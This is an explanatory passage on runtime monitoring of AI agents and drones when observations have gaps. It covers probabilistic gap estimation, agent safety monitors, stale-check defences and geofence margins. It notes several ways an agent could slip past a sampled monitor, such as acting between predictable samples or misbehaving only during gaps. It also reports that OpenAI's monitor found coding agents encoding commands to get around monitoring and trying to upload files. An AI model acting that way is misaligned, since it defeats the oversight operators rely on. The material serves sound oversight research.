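In a gap, the monitor has no event to put into the formula, so it goes through every event that each hidden state could produce, moves the automaton accordingly and weights the results by their probabilities. It repeats this once for each missing event, averaging over the possible numbers of missing events if the number is unknown. Finally, it divides the sum of α over the automaton states that satisfy the rule by the sum over all states.

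For example, suppose the log shows a command, a dispatch and then one missing event. The missing event was a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90, a failure with probability 0.03 and something else with probability 0.07. In this model, only a success or a failure can come right before a new command, so if the next recorded event is a new command, the probability of a success rises to 0.97.

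Stoller and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated logs, half of which broke the rule. The logs averaged 587 events. They learned a six-state model from half the logs and removed 47% of the events from the other half, which they used for testing. They then grouped the test logs by estimated probability and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its logs that satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 when the monitor ignored the gaps and applied the rule to the remaining events.

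The test favoured the method. The monitor was given the location of each gap and the fact that each hid exactly one event. The researchers also used the original logs to work out which command each missing event belonged to, which a real monitor couldn't do. The score measures only whether the probabilities are right on average. A monitor that gave every log a 50% chance of satisfying the rule would score perfectly if half of them did, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which logs to investigate.

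A model can also use evidence from other observers to estimate what happened during a gap. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) describes a rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting on its own, 90% of messages are routine pings and the rest tell it to stop or change speed, so a missing message was most likely a ping. The rover can also ask nearby rovers what they received. If none of them received a command that Earth always broadcasts to all rovers, the missing message was probably not that command.

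These estimates assume that the loss of an event does not depend on what the event was. The assumption fails if an agent's visits to the forbidden region cause the gaps, for example by opening so many connections that the log overflows. If a gap is five times as likely when the agent enters the region as when it doesn't, the chance of an entry in the example with two "near" samples rises from 14.9% to 47%.

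### Cheaper estimates and peeks

Switching off the monitor saves computation, but estimating the state can cancel the saving. *Monitoring with uncertainty* reports that the exact method often needed more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events themselves. The paper therefore also presents a version that computes the possible updates in advance and stores them in a table. If a new result is close enough to one in the table, the program reuses the old one. This makes the monitor fast, but greater accuracy requires a larger table, and the designer must know in advance how long the gaps might be.

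A *particle filter* replaces the full calculation with a few hundred simulated copies of the system, called particles. In *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues move each particle at random according to the hidden Markov model and weight it by how well it fits the next recorded event. The program then draws a new set from these particles, usually copying those with high weights several times and dropping those with low weights. During a gap, it also generates the missing events separately for each particle. The estimated probability of a state is the weighted share of particles in it.

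The method also uses a *peek*, a low-overhead check of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. In the paper's example, a program may access protected data only while it holds a lock. After a gap, the monitor checks whether the program holds the lock and discards every particle inconsistent with the result.

The table shows the memory each method needed and its average error in estimating whether the program held the lock. In the test, one or two events were missing after every recorded event.

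| Method | Memory | Error, one event missing | Error, two missing | Error, two missing, with peeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 480 bytes | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Precomputed table | 361,240 bytes | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Particle filter | 3,380 bytes (150 particles) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The particle filter ran about twice as fast as the exact method in this test. Its error was also lower, partly because the researchers measured error as the distance between the estimated probability and the true answer of 0 or 1. If the lock is held 70% of the time, always estimating 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while always estimating 1 gives 0.30. The measure therefore favors overconfidence, which is harmful when an operator needs a calibrated probability.

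Kalajdzic and colleagues did not report how well the methods estimated actual violations, because violations were too rare in the test. Particle filters are especially unreliable for rare events. If the chance of an entry is 0.1%, then 86% of the time a filter with 150 independent particles will have none in the forbidden state and will estimate the chance as zero.

A peek greatly reduces uncertainty about the present, but it may reveal little about what happened since the last one. Whether or not the program holds the lock now, it could have accessed protected data without the lock a moment earlier. To detect a past entry, the monitor should check something that an entry changes permanently, such as a connection counter that the agent can't reset.

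### Predicting violations by language-model agents

Recent monitors for language-model agents use Markov chains mainly to predict violations, so that they can intervene before one happens. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) describe each state by a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Their system learns a chain from recorded runs and computes the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

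In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10.4% of its tasks. Warning it instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1%, and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on harmless drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. At 0.7, the longest average warning time was 38.66 seconds, but it raised a false alarm on every harmless drive.

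They learned each chain from only 30 runs. To keep the error of the predicted probability within 0.1 with 95% confidence, they calculate that the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs. This guarantee covers errors from having too few runs, but not errors from a poor choice of states. In the stove example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, but the chain records only whether the time limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago is therefore in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, and gets the same prediction.

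*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar method to office tasks. It assigns the agent one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the data the agent has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It then looks up the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, using a separate chain for each of four kinds of task.

The researchers collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment and used 72 of them for testing. They compared SafetyDrift with a monitor that flags certain tools and with a language model that judges each action, either alone or with the last three actions as context. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

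| Monitor | Violating runs detected (of 38) | False alarms (of 34 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% [30, 60] | 55.9% [39, 71] |
| Model judge, one action | 52.6% [37, 68] | 38.2% [24, 55] |
| Model judge, three actions | 57.9% [42, 72] | 47.1% [31, 63] |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% [83, 99] | 11.8% [5, 27] |

SafetyDrift raised its alarm 3.7 steps before the violation on average. The intervals show that its higher detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the Markov chain caused it. In the full data set, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 system-administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. The data split kept this mix. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it began would therefore catch about 36 of the 38 violations and raise about 4 false alarms, the same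 result as SafetyDrift.

The labels also favour SafetyDrift, because the same rules define both its risk levels and what counts as a violation. If an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, that counts as a violation even if the agent removed everything sensitive before sending it. A judge that correctly approved the email would be marked as having missed a violation. The paper also finds that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but this result follows from the chain having no state for finishing the task.

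Neither system, as tested, estimates what happened in a past gap. An operator could do this with the systems' chains by also using the first sample after the gap, as in the three-state example.

### Upper bounds without assuming independence

Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor uses past events to assess an action the agent is about to take. In one example, an agent uses a tool to remove any sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and prepares to send it to an outside company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%.

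File A being sensitive and the tool failing may not be independent events, because the tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that file A contains. The monitor therefore finds the highest probability consistent with the three numbers. The chance that file A is sensitive and the tool fails can't exceed 0.1, the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding the 0.2 for file B gives an upper bound of 0.3. The difference between this bound and the estimate that assumes independence can be much larger in other cases. If the agent runs the same tool twice, the chance of two failures is 0.01 if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the tool misses the same data both times.

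An exact calculation must consider every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each event. The monitor tracks only the probabilities of single events and pairs, which gives a bound that is never too low but may be too high. On two sets of agent runs, the monitor took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and blocked every action whose exact upper bound exceeded the threshold. This result shows that the approximation is close, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the monitor would stop, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out the most complex runs.

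Adding the chances also gives a bound for gaps. If ten gaps each have a 2% chance of hiding an entry, the chance of at least one entry is at most 20%, however the gaps are related. But the bound grows quickly with the number of gaps. With 50 gaps it reaches 100%, although the chance would be 64% if the gaps were independent and only 2% if either all of them hid an entry or none did. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method on long runs. The bound also requires that we know how often each tool fails and that attackers can't make it fail more often.

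### When the agent changes

All these methods use past behaviour to fill in what the monitor did not observe, so they fail when the agent, its tasks or its tools change. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's results, the chance of a violation within five steps of the "mild" risk level was 85% in communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging. If an operator fits a model to debugging tasks and then gives the agent access to email, the old estimates could be far too low. Changing the agent's language model may matter less than changing its tasks. The researchers found similar patterns with Claude Haiku, but they ran it only 19 times.

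A new tool can open a route that the old chain treats as impossible. In the three-state example, the agent can't go directly from far to forbidden. If the monitor observes it far and then far again four steps later, the chance of an entry in between is 0.07%. Now suppose a new tool lets the agent go directly from far to forbidden, with a 5% chance at each step when it is far. The true chance of an entry rises to 2.5%, but the old chain still gives 0.07%.

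The operator can refit the model, but this requires complete logs of the new behaviour. Collecting them means monitoring the agent fully for a while, which sampling may have been meant to avoid. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's tests, the accuracy of predicting the next state levelled off after roughly 200 runs. Until the operator has logged enough runs, the estimates describe the agent's old behaviour. ProbGuard does not update its chain while the agent is running.

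Even a well-fitted model may estimate the rate of entries poorly, because they are rare. If an agent has taken 300 steps from the near state without an entry, the observed rate is zero, and the chain will always give an unseen entry zero probability. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one imaginary observation for every move its designer considers possible. With three possible moves, the estimated rate becomes 1 in 303, or about 0.3%. Any move the designer has ruled out still has an estimated rate of zero.

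An operator can instead use a confidence bound, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest for tool failures. After 300 steps without an entry, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of an entry between two near samples four steps apart is 3%. If the operator knows only that the rate is between 2% and 10%, the chance is between 6% and 29%. A range this wide reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, but it may leave the operator unsure whether to investigate the gap. It also covers only the uncertainty the operator thought to include. For example, a range for the near-to-forbidden rate does not account for a new tool that opens a route from far.

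The forward algorithm can give some warning, because the sum of all its α values is the probability of the recorded events under the model. If new logs are much less probable than old ones of the same length, the agent's behaviour has probably changed. However, an agent that behaves differently only during the gaps can leave the same samples as before. Their probability under the model then does not drop, and refitting the model to them reproduces the old estimates.

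## Deciding when to look

Each look at an agent uses resources, such as radio time for a drone or a language model call for a software agent. The designer can therefore look only a limited number of times and has to decide when.

### Five schedules compared

In the table, the fixed, random and near-the-region schedules each use 1,440 looks a day, and the agent is near the forbidden region 10% of the time. The delays assume that a visit to the region lasts until the monitor detects it.

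| When the monitor looks | Cost | Chance of catching a 6-second visit | Delay in finding a long visit | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 seconds | 1,440 looks a day | 10% | 30 seconds on average, 60 at most | Times and load known in advance |
| At random times | 1,440 looks a day on average | 9.5% | 60 seconds on average, no maximum | Times unknown, load nearly constant |
| Every 6 seconds near the region, never elsewhere | 1,440 looks a day | 100% near, 0% elsewhere | 6 seconds at most near, unlimited elsewhere | Load depends on where the agent goes |
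| At every relevant event | One look per event | 100% if the event reaches the monitor, otherwise 0% | Almost none, and the look can come before the action | Load comes in bursts |
| Constant cheap watcher that calls an expensive monitor | Cheap watching plus one expensive call per flag | Chance that the watcher flags the visit and the monitor then recognises it | Reaction times of both added together | Number of expensive calls varies |

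Fixed intervals suit an operator who needs a firm limit on the detection delay. Sampling at random times makes the average delay longer because some gaps are long, and the agent is more likely to enter during a long gap than a short one. With random sampling, the delay exceeds three minutes in 5% of long visits. However, random samples can't synchronize with a repeating task. An agent able to learn a fixed schedule could act between samples, but it can't predict the next random sample from the times of past ones.

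A compromise is to look once at a random moment in each minute. This catches a 6-second visit almost 10% of the time and detects a long visit after 35 seconds on average and two minutes at most. The looks are easier to predict than with fully random sampling, because every minute contains exactly one.

An event-triggered monitor runs only when the agent acts, so it uses almost no computation while the agent is idle, but a script that opens thousands of connections can slow the monitor down. Comparing a host name with a list takes so little computation that a network proxy can do it for every connection, and sampling would only introduce gaps. Sampling makes sense when each check takes a lot of computation, as when a language model has to interpret a screenshot, or when the monitor can't intercept the agent's actions, as with the drone.

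### Using more looks near the region

A monitor that spreads 1,440 looks evenly over a day looks every 60 seconds and has a 10% chance of catching a 6-second visit to the region. If the agent is near the region for only 10% of the day, or 8,640 seconds, the monitor can use all its looks during that time. It then looks every 6 seconds and catches every 6-second visit. Looking at random times at the same average rate would catch 63% of these visits.

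This works only if the monitor correctly judges when the agent is near. If it judges the agent to be far away during a visit, it doesn't look and misses the visit. If this happened for 30% of visits, the monitor would still catch 70%, compared with 10% from even spacing. Even spacing would be better only if the monitor misjudged more than 90% of visits.

However, the average does not show two weaknesses. The monitor can make the same mistake every time the agent takes a particular route, in which case it will never detect visits by that route. If each visit had an independent 10% chance of being detected, daily visits by that route would probably be discovered within a few weeks. The monitor will also miss an hour-long visit if it estimates throughout that the agent is far away, whereas evenly spaced checks would detect the visit within a minute.

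The designer can reduce both risks by reserving a tenth of the looks for times when the agent seems far away. These 144 looks are nine minutes apart, so they catch only 1.1% of 6-second visits but every stay longer than nine minutes. When the agent seems near, the interval between looks grows from 6 to 6.7 seconds, which lowers detection of 6-second visits from 100% to 90%. If a reserved look shows the agent inside the region, the operator also learns that the definition of "near" is wrong.

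Defining "near" too broadly wastes looks. If the monitor counts the agent as near for 20% of the day instead of 10%, the interval between looks doubles to 12 seconds and the monitor catches only half of the 6-second visits.

A drone's top speed determines how long a monitor can safely wait between observations. A drone 1,500 metres from a no-fly zone with a top speed of 15 metres per second can't enter for 100 seconds, so the monitor can wait that long before looking again. AliDrone's adaptive sampling relies on the same limit. The safe wait shrinks to zero at the edge of the zone, so the designer also has to set a minimum interval between observations.

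For a software agent, being near a forbidden region can mean having access to it. The monitor can switch to a faster schedule when the agent logs in to the payroll network, and a quick check of the list of active sessions can confirm that the agent is still logged in. This fails if the agent can reach payroll without logging in.

### The longest interval that loses no change

For a program with known instructions and minimum running times, the longest safe sampling interval is the shortest possible time between two changes to a monitored variable. To find it, Bonakdarpour and colleagues draw the program as a graph, with arrows from each instruction to those that can follow it, and label each arrow with the shortest time that step can take. They then remove every instruction that does not change a monitored variable, adding together the times on the arrows they join, and take the shortest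 time left on the graph.

In a small example, a program sets the variable b and then, one time unit later, the variable c. The monitor must sample every time unit to observe both changes separately. If the program runs more slowly than expected, the changes are further apart, so the same sampling interval still works.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that a monitor with this interval reaches the same verdict as one that receives every change, provided the rule does not refer to the next state. For example, the monitor can check that an approval comes before an upload, but not that the upload is the very next step, because the program may pass through other states between two samples.

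Intervals this short waste many samples. In one test program, the monitor took 209,213 samples that showed no change since the previous one. The program ran 1.33 times as long as it did with an event-triggered monitor.

Saving some of the changes in memory lengthens the interval. In the small example, saving the change to c lets the interval grow from one time unit to three. The designer may still want to limit the interval to keep the detection delay short.

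Since memory is limited, the program should save as few changes as possible. Finding the smallest sufficient set is *NP-complete*. A proposed set is easy to check, but no known method finds the smallest one quickly for every large program.

The proof uses *vertex cover*, a known NP-complete problem. The task is to choose the fewest dots in a drawing so that every line connecting two dots has a chosen dot on at least one end. In the proof, each dot represents a change to a monitored variable, and each line represents a step of one time unit between two changes. To sample every two time units, the program must save at least one of the two changes that each line connects. The smallest set of changes to save is therefore the smallest vertex cover, and a fast method for finding one would also find the other. The problem stays NP-complete even if the monitor samples only at the start and end of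 the program.

The test programs were small enough for a standard optimisation program to solve the problem in 56 seconds on average. With intervals 50 and 100 times the original, no sample was redundant. One program needed 5,088 bits of memory for the 100-fold interval, and its running time under monitoring fell by 57%. In three programs, sampling with memory added less overhead than the event-triggered monitor, but in others it added more.

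Loops limit the method because they may repeat an unknown number of times and fill any amount of memory. The program must therefore leave at least one change in each loop unsaved, and for one test program this prevented any increase in the interval. The researchers avoided this by estimating the maximum number of repetitions from trial runs, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

In one tested program, the event-triggered monitor had less total overhead than the time-triggered ones, but its busiest periods contained more calls than theirs. A control system with hard deadlines has to reserve enough computing time for those periods, so it may need more capacity for the event-triggered monitor despite its lower average overhead.

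### Approvals that go stale

An approval before an action is also a sample. A person or monitor checks the state and permits the action, but the agent acts later. If the state changes in between, the approval no longer applies. For example, a monitor might approve the upload of a harmless status report just before another program overwrites the file with a confidential inventory. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

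Agents that use tools often check a condition in one call and act on it in another. An agent may find a free hour in a calendar, for example, but someone else may take it before the agent books it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo with at least two tool calls each and judged by hand that in 56 of them, the check could be out of date by the time the agent acted. In the tasks based on the messaging service Slack, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls. Merging them into a single tool reduced this to 0.07 seconds, because the agent no longer stopped to interpret the first result.

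Finding the risky pairs automatically was harder. Lilienthal and Hong asked GPT-4o to label pairs of tools from their descriptions and built a monitor from the labels. The monitor detected 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. A tool's description doesn't show what the user asked for or which facts the agent is relying on. Rewriting the user's request to discourage stale checks only reduced risky plans from 55 to 53.

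With all the defences together, the share of runs with a stale-check risk fell from 12% to 8%. But 55 of the 66 plans (83%) had been labelled risky by hand. A detector that finds 14% of those would flag about 12% of all plans, so the reported fall may cover only the cases it could detect.

Web pages can change while a browser agent is planning its next click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. Some pages moved or covered the target, some changed a price or another value, and some had a code or form that expired. Seven agents failed on all 14. The other three identified buttons by their place in the page's code instead of their position on the screen, so they coped with layout changes but still acted on outdated prices and expired codes.

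The researchers' defence records every relevant change to the page while the agent plans and checks the record just before the action. If anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Because it keeps a record instead of comparing two snapshots, it can also detect a change that has since been undone.

Jiang and colleagues added this defence to one agent and ran each case ten times. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the defence and in none with it. A warning in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action.

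These results measure wrong actions, not completed tasks. The researchers chose the pages because they change, so a defence that stopped the agent at every change would score perfectly. On ordinary websites, a refreshed advertisement can stop the agent, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this will cause needless pauses.

Desktop agents can also act on an outdated screen. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action over ten OSWorld tasks (range 3.18 to 13.23 seconds). If the relevant part of the screen changes at random once a minute on average, the chance of a change is 10% in 6.51 seconds but only 0.2% in the 0.13 seconds that remain with Jiang and colleagues' defence. Checking the screen again just before the action can therefore prevent most of these errors, if the check detects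 the change.

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each click and cancels the click in any of three situations:

- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target looks different.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels outside that square have changed.
- A new window has a title containing a word such as "warning" or "security".

On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a threshold of 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. Harmless activity on the test desktop, such as a clock update, changed less than 0.05% of the screen. The smallest intrusion that the monitor had to catch at this threshold, a banner in the corner, changed 1.1%.

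In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the defence cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which an unexpected window appeared. It cancelled no clicks in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%. Each check took less than 0.1 seconds.

The defence cancelled only one click in 45 trials where the page changed what a click would do but looked the same, and it did so because of an unrelated animation. Detecting such changes requires access to the page's code, which Jiang and colleagues' defence uses.

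The defence also missed one visible change in 45 trials with another model. The model took 35.2 seconds to choose its action, and the unexpected window had closed after 30. The second look found the original screen and could not reveal what had happened in between. (The paper gives the detection rate as 99.3%, but 44 out of 45 is 97.8%.)

The 0.2% threshold is much less useful when the screen changes often. When Su and colleagues gave their agents a pixel check based on Xu's, success on dynamic web tasks fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with the larger model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with the smaller one. Most of the losses came from live dashboards and brief notifications, where the check could not distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong. The check did not reduce success on the desktop tasks, where the screen changed less.

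Any second look leaves some gap before the action, and the only way to remove it is to make the check part of the action. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and carry out the click only if the condition still holds. A proxy that checks the host as it opens the connection already works this way. For the status report, the monitor could approve a fingerprint of the file's contents, and the proxy could compare it with the data the agent sends.

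### A cheap watcher that decides when the agent looks

Su and colleagues' NightWatch replaces the agent's fixed waiting times with a small model that watches the screen. With 0.8 billion parameters, the model is small enough to answer in a fraction of a second. It answers questions from a fixed list of 16 when the pixels change noticeably, and at regular intervals on a static loading screen. The questions include whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page has finished loading, and whether the button the agent is about to press is still there.

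NightWatch applies simple thresholds to the answers to decide when to intervene. If a new dialog or error appears while the agent is reasoning, it cancels the reasoning and gives the agent a new screenshot. If the target of a planned click has disappeared, it discards the click. After an action, it wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled.

A still screen may just be loading, so the small model has to predict whether the stillness will last. The researchers trained it on recordings of earlier runs, labelling each still moment by whether the screen changed again soon after.

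The table shows results for the larger model on 100 OSWorld desktop tasks, each run three times. "Extra images" is Li and Shi's interface without its list of page elements, and "pixel check" is the one based on Xu's defence.

| | Fixed waits | Extra images | Pixel check | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 63.0% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Looks taken before the screen was ready | 9.6% | 3.5% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
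| Actions based on an outdated screen | 17.4% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Time per task outside the model's reasoning | 197 s | 266 s | 219 s | 133 s |
| Total time per task | 666 s | 789 s | 701 s | 615 s |

NightWatch halved the share of outdated actions and reduced the time spent outside reasoning by a third. Total time fell by only 8%, because the agent spends most of each task reasoning. The differences in completed tasks are small compared with the variation between runs.

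On the dynamic web tasks, NightWatch's final check reduced the share of clicks whose target had changed from 15.9% to 3.6%. The smaller model's success rate didn't change. The larger model's rose by 4.7 points, but it is uncertain how much of that gain came from NightWatch. When the researchers repeated the fixed waits within their own software, success was 33.3% instead of 39.5%, so two versions of the same schedule differed by more than the gain.

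The watcher has to be fast as well as accurate. A 27-billion-parameter model answered the same questions but took 7.6 seconds per call, and agents using it completed 32.7% of the web tasks. Rules based only on pixel changes were fast but didn't separate important changes from unimportant ones, and agents using them completed 30.6%.

NightWatch is meant to help agents finish tasks, so none of its questions concern forbidden regions. A monitor could use the same design with a question such as "Does the address bar show a host that is not on the list?", and pass anything suspicious to a larger model. At ten images a second, the watcher receives 864,000 images a day. If the operator's budget covers 1,440 calls a day to the larger model, the watcher can flag at most one image in 600.

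The larger model can't correct the watcher's misses, because it never receives those images. If the watcher flags 90% of visits and the larger model recognises 90% of the visits it receives, together they catch 81%. A 6-second visit gives the watcher 60 images, but they may all look alike, so a watcher that fails to recognise the first will probably fail on the rest.

### Reviewing the record afterwards

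If a complete record exists, a monitor can also read it after the agent has acted. The designer then has to decide how soon to read it, but a delay won't cause the monitor to miss an event. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor of this kind for the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and passed more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

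OpenAI reported that the monitor had found agents encoding commands to get around monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no real cases of sabotage or scheming. A reviewer with the whole record can interpret an action in light of earlier steps, and the agent can keep working during the review. But an agent that acts every ten seconds can take another 180 actions in 30 minutes, and a single action may be enough to upload a file. NightWatch can cancel an action before it happens, but its decision is based mainly on a few recent images.

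The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor reads, not the share of violations it catches. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but this tests it only on behaviour that people had noticed. Because a single model might share the agent's faults, OpenAI has several models, including older ones, read each record.

The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, so it was not a random sample of the traffic. The monitor will never catch a violation in a setup that stays outside its coverage, however often the agent runs there.

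## Placing the alarm line and limiting false alarms

An alarm line at the edge of the forbidden region leaves no room for gaps, errors or delays. Moving the line outwards catches more visits and gives earlier warning, but it also raises alarms about agents that would have stayed outside. To detect every visit by a drone, the guard band of vT/2 plus the position error is enough. If only the yearly totals have to match, the smaller correction for random motion is enough. To stop a drone before it enters, the line must be farther out than the guard band puts it.

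### Adding up the distances

Suppose a drone flies at up to 15 metres per second and reports its position every two seconds, with an error of up to five metres. The ground station takes one second to process a report and get an order to the drone, which then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the drone reports from just outside the alarm line and then flies straight at the zone at top speed.

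| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Flight until the next report | 15 × 2 | 30 |
| Position error | | 5 |
| Flight until the order arrives | 15 × 1 | 15 |
| Braking | 15² / (2 × 5) | 22.5 |
| Total | | 72.5 |

The alarm line therefore belongs 72.5 metres from the zone, whereas detection alone would need 20. With reports every ten seconds, that distance rises to 192.5 metres. Allowing for one lost report adds the distance flown in one reporting interval, which is 30 metres in the original example.

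Lowering the drone's speed shortens every part except the position error. At 5 metres per second, the total is 22.5 metres, but only if the drone can't speed up between reports. A drone that reports a speed of 5 metres per second and then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared reaches top speed by the next report. It covers 20 metres instead of 10, and the total is 62.5 metres. With reports this far apart, a line that depends on the last reported speed saves little distance.

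### Weighing the two errors

The 72.5 metres allow for everything going wrong at once, which may almost never happen. Suppose each false alarm costs an operator $100 in delay, and a year of flights would produce the following results at three possible alarm lines.

| Alarm line | False alarms | Entries | Total cost if an entry costs $5,000 | Total cost if an entry costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
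| 40 m | 100 | 3 | $25,000 | $160,000 |
| 55 m | 180 | 1 | $23,000 | $68,000 |
| 72.5 m | 400 | 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The best line is at 55 metres if an entry costs $5,000 and at 72.5 metres if it costs $50,000. The operator will know the rate of false alarms much more accurately than the rate of entries, because the difference between one and three entries a year could easily be chance.

The same costs can be used to decide whether to raise an alarm in a single case. If the chance of an entry is p, an alarm is worth raising when p times the cost of an entry exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If an entry costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $100, the threshold for p is about 2%. If an entry costs $50,000 instead, the threshold is about 0.2%. A monitor that estimates p from a Markov chain can use this threshold as its alarm line, provided its estimates are accurate at such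 low probabilities.

### Graded boundaries and NASA's Safeguard

A designer can also draw several lines, with a mild response at the outermost and a drastic one close to the region. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes a NASA device that rides on a drone, works independently of its autopilot, and uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the edge of the forbidden region. The termination boundary lies a distance ε outside it, where ε is the furthest the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight. The warning boundary lies farther out, at a distance of ρε, where the operator chooses a factor ρ greater than 1.

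When the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone away. At the termination boundary, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that may cut the motors or open a parachute, so a broken autopilot can't prevent this. Safeguard recalculates ε during the flight, and both outer boundaries move outwards as the drone speeds up.

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) lists four parts of ε: the path of the falling drone, the navigation error, a buffer that the operator can add to the landing distance, and a small allowance for smoothing the boundary. For the falling path, Safeguard assumes that the drone accelerates for 0.55 seconds before it starts to fall. The operator sets this acceleration, which must also account for wind and for the lift of propellers that are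 still spinning down.

In one test, the drone was 28.5 metres up and flying level at 4.9 metres per second when Safeguard cut its power. The operator had set accelerations of 4 metres per second squared horizontally and 2 vertically. Over 0.55 seconds, these add 2.2 metres per second of forward speed and 1.1 of upward speed. The drone would then take about 2.5 seconds to reach the ground and, at a forward speed of 7.1 metres per second, would travel about 18 metres. It actually travelled about 15. Without the added acceleration, the calculation would have underestimated the distance, giving less than 12 metres.

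In the other test, the drone surged upwards before it could begin its approach to the boundary, went into an emergency descent and drifted downwind while the pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone landed about 17.9 metres further on, still inside the permitted area. For this flight, the operator had set the horizontal acceleration to only 2 metres per second squared, which gives a falling path of about 14.5 metres. The other parts of ε probably covered the remaining distance of about 3.4 metres.

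These were the only two real terminations in 48 flights, and they happened in winds of six and eight knots, so they provide little evidence about strong wind. In a follow-up paper, also called *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues list wind as unfinished work. They suggest assuming the worst wind in the forecast or grounding drones above a certain wind speed.

Young and colleagues also flew a drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangular area with Safeguard's signals disconnected. They found no false alarms or missed detections, which means the signals matched the boundaries Safeguard had calculated. The test did not show whether those boundaries were in the right place or how many harmless flights they would interrupt. The same limit applies to an earlier test by Dill and colleagues, in which the software correctly classified a million random points as permitted or forbidden.

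In another flight, the drone approached a no-fly zone at 8 metres per second, and the warning signal made it stop and back away. It approached twice more at lower speeds, and each time Safeguard sent the warning when the drone was closer to the zone. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and the termination signal made the drone land before it reached the zone. They used a landing instead of a power cut to avoid damaging the drone, so this flight did not test the calculated falling distance.

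The strip between the two outer boundaries must be wide enough for the drone to respond to the warning. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues say in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that when a pilot has to act, the timing should include data transmission, processing and human response. A drone that fails at 8 metres per second and a height of 30 metres travels about 20 metres horizontally as it falls, so ε is about 20 metres if its other parts are ignored. An autopilot that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 14.4 metres to stop, so ρ must be at least 1.7. A pilot who takes three seconds to react needs 30.4 metres, which raises ρ to about 2.5. The operator should choose ρ for the drone's highest speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while ε grows only roughly in proportion to speed.

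Safeguard treats missing evidence as a violation. Both signals start in the "violation" state, so the drone can't take off until Safeguard has enough data to clear it. Geuther and colleagues' version also ends the flight if either of its two GPS sources fails or if they disagree too much. Ending the flight protects people outside the permitted area, but it means a sensor fault can cause a crash even when the drone is far from the boundary.

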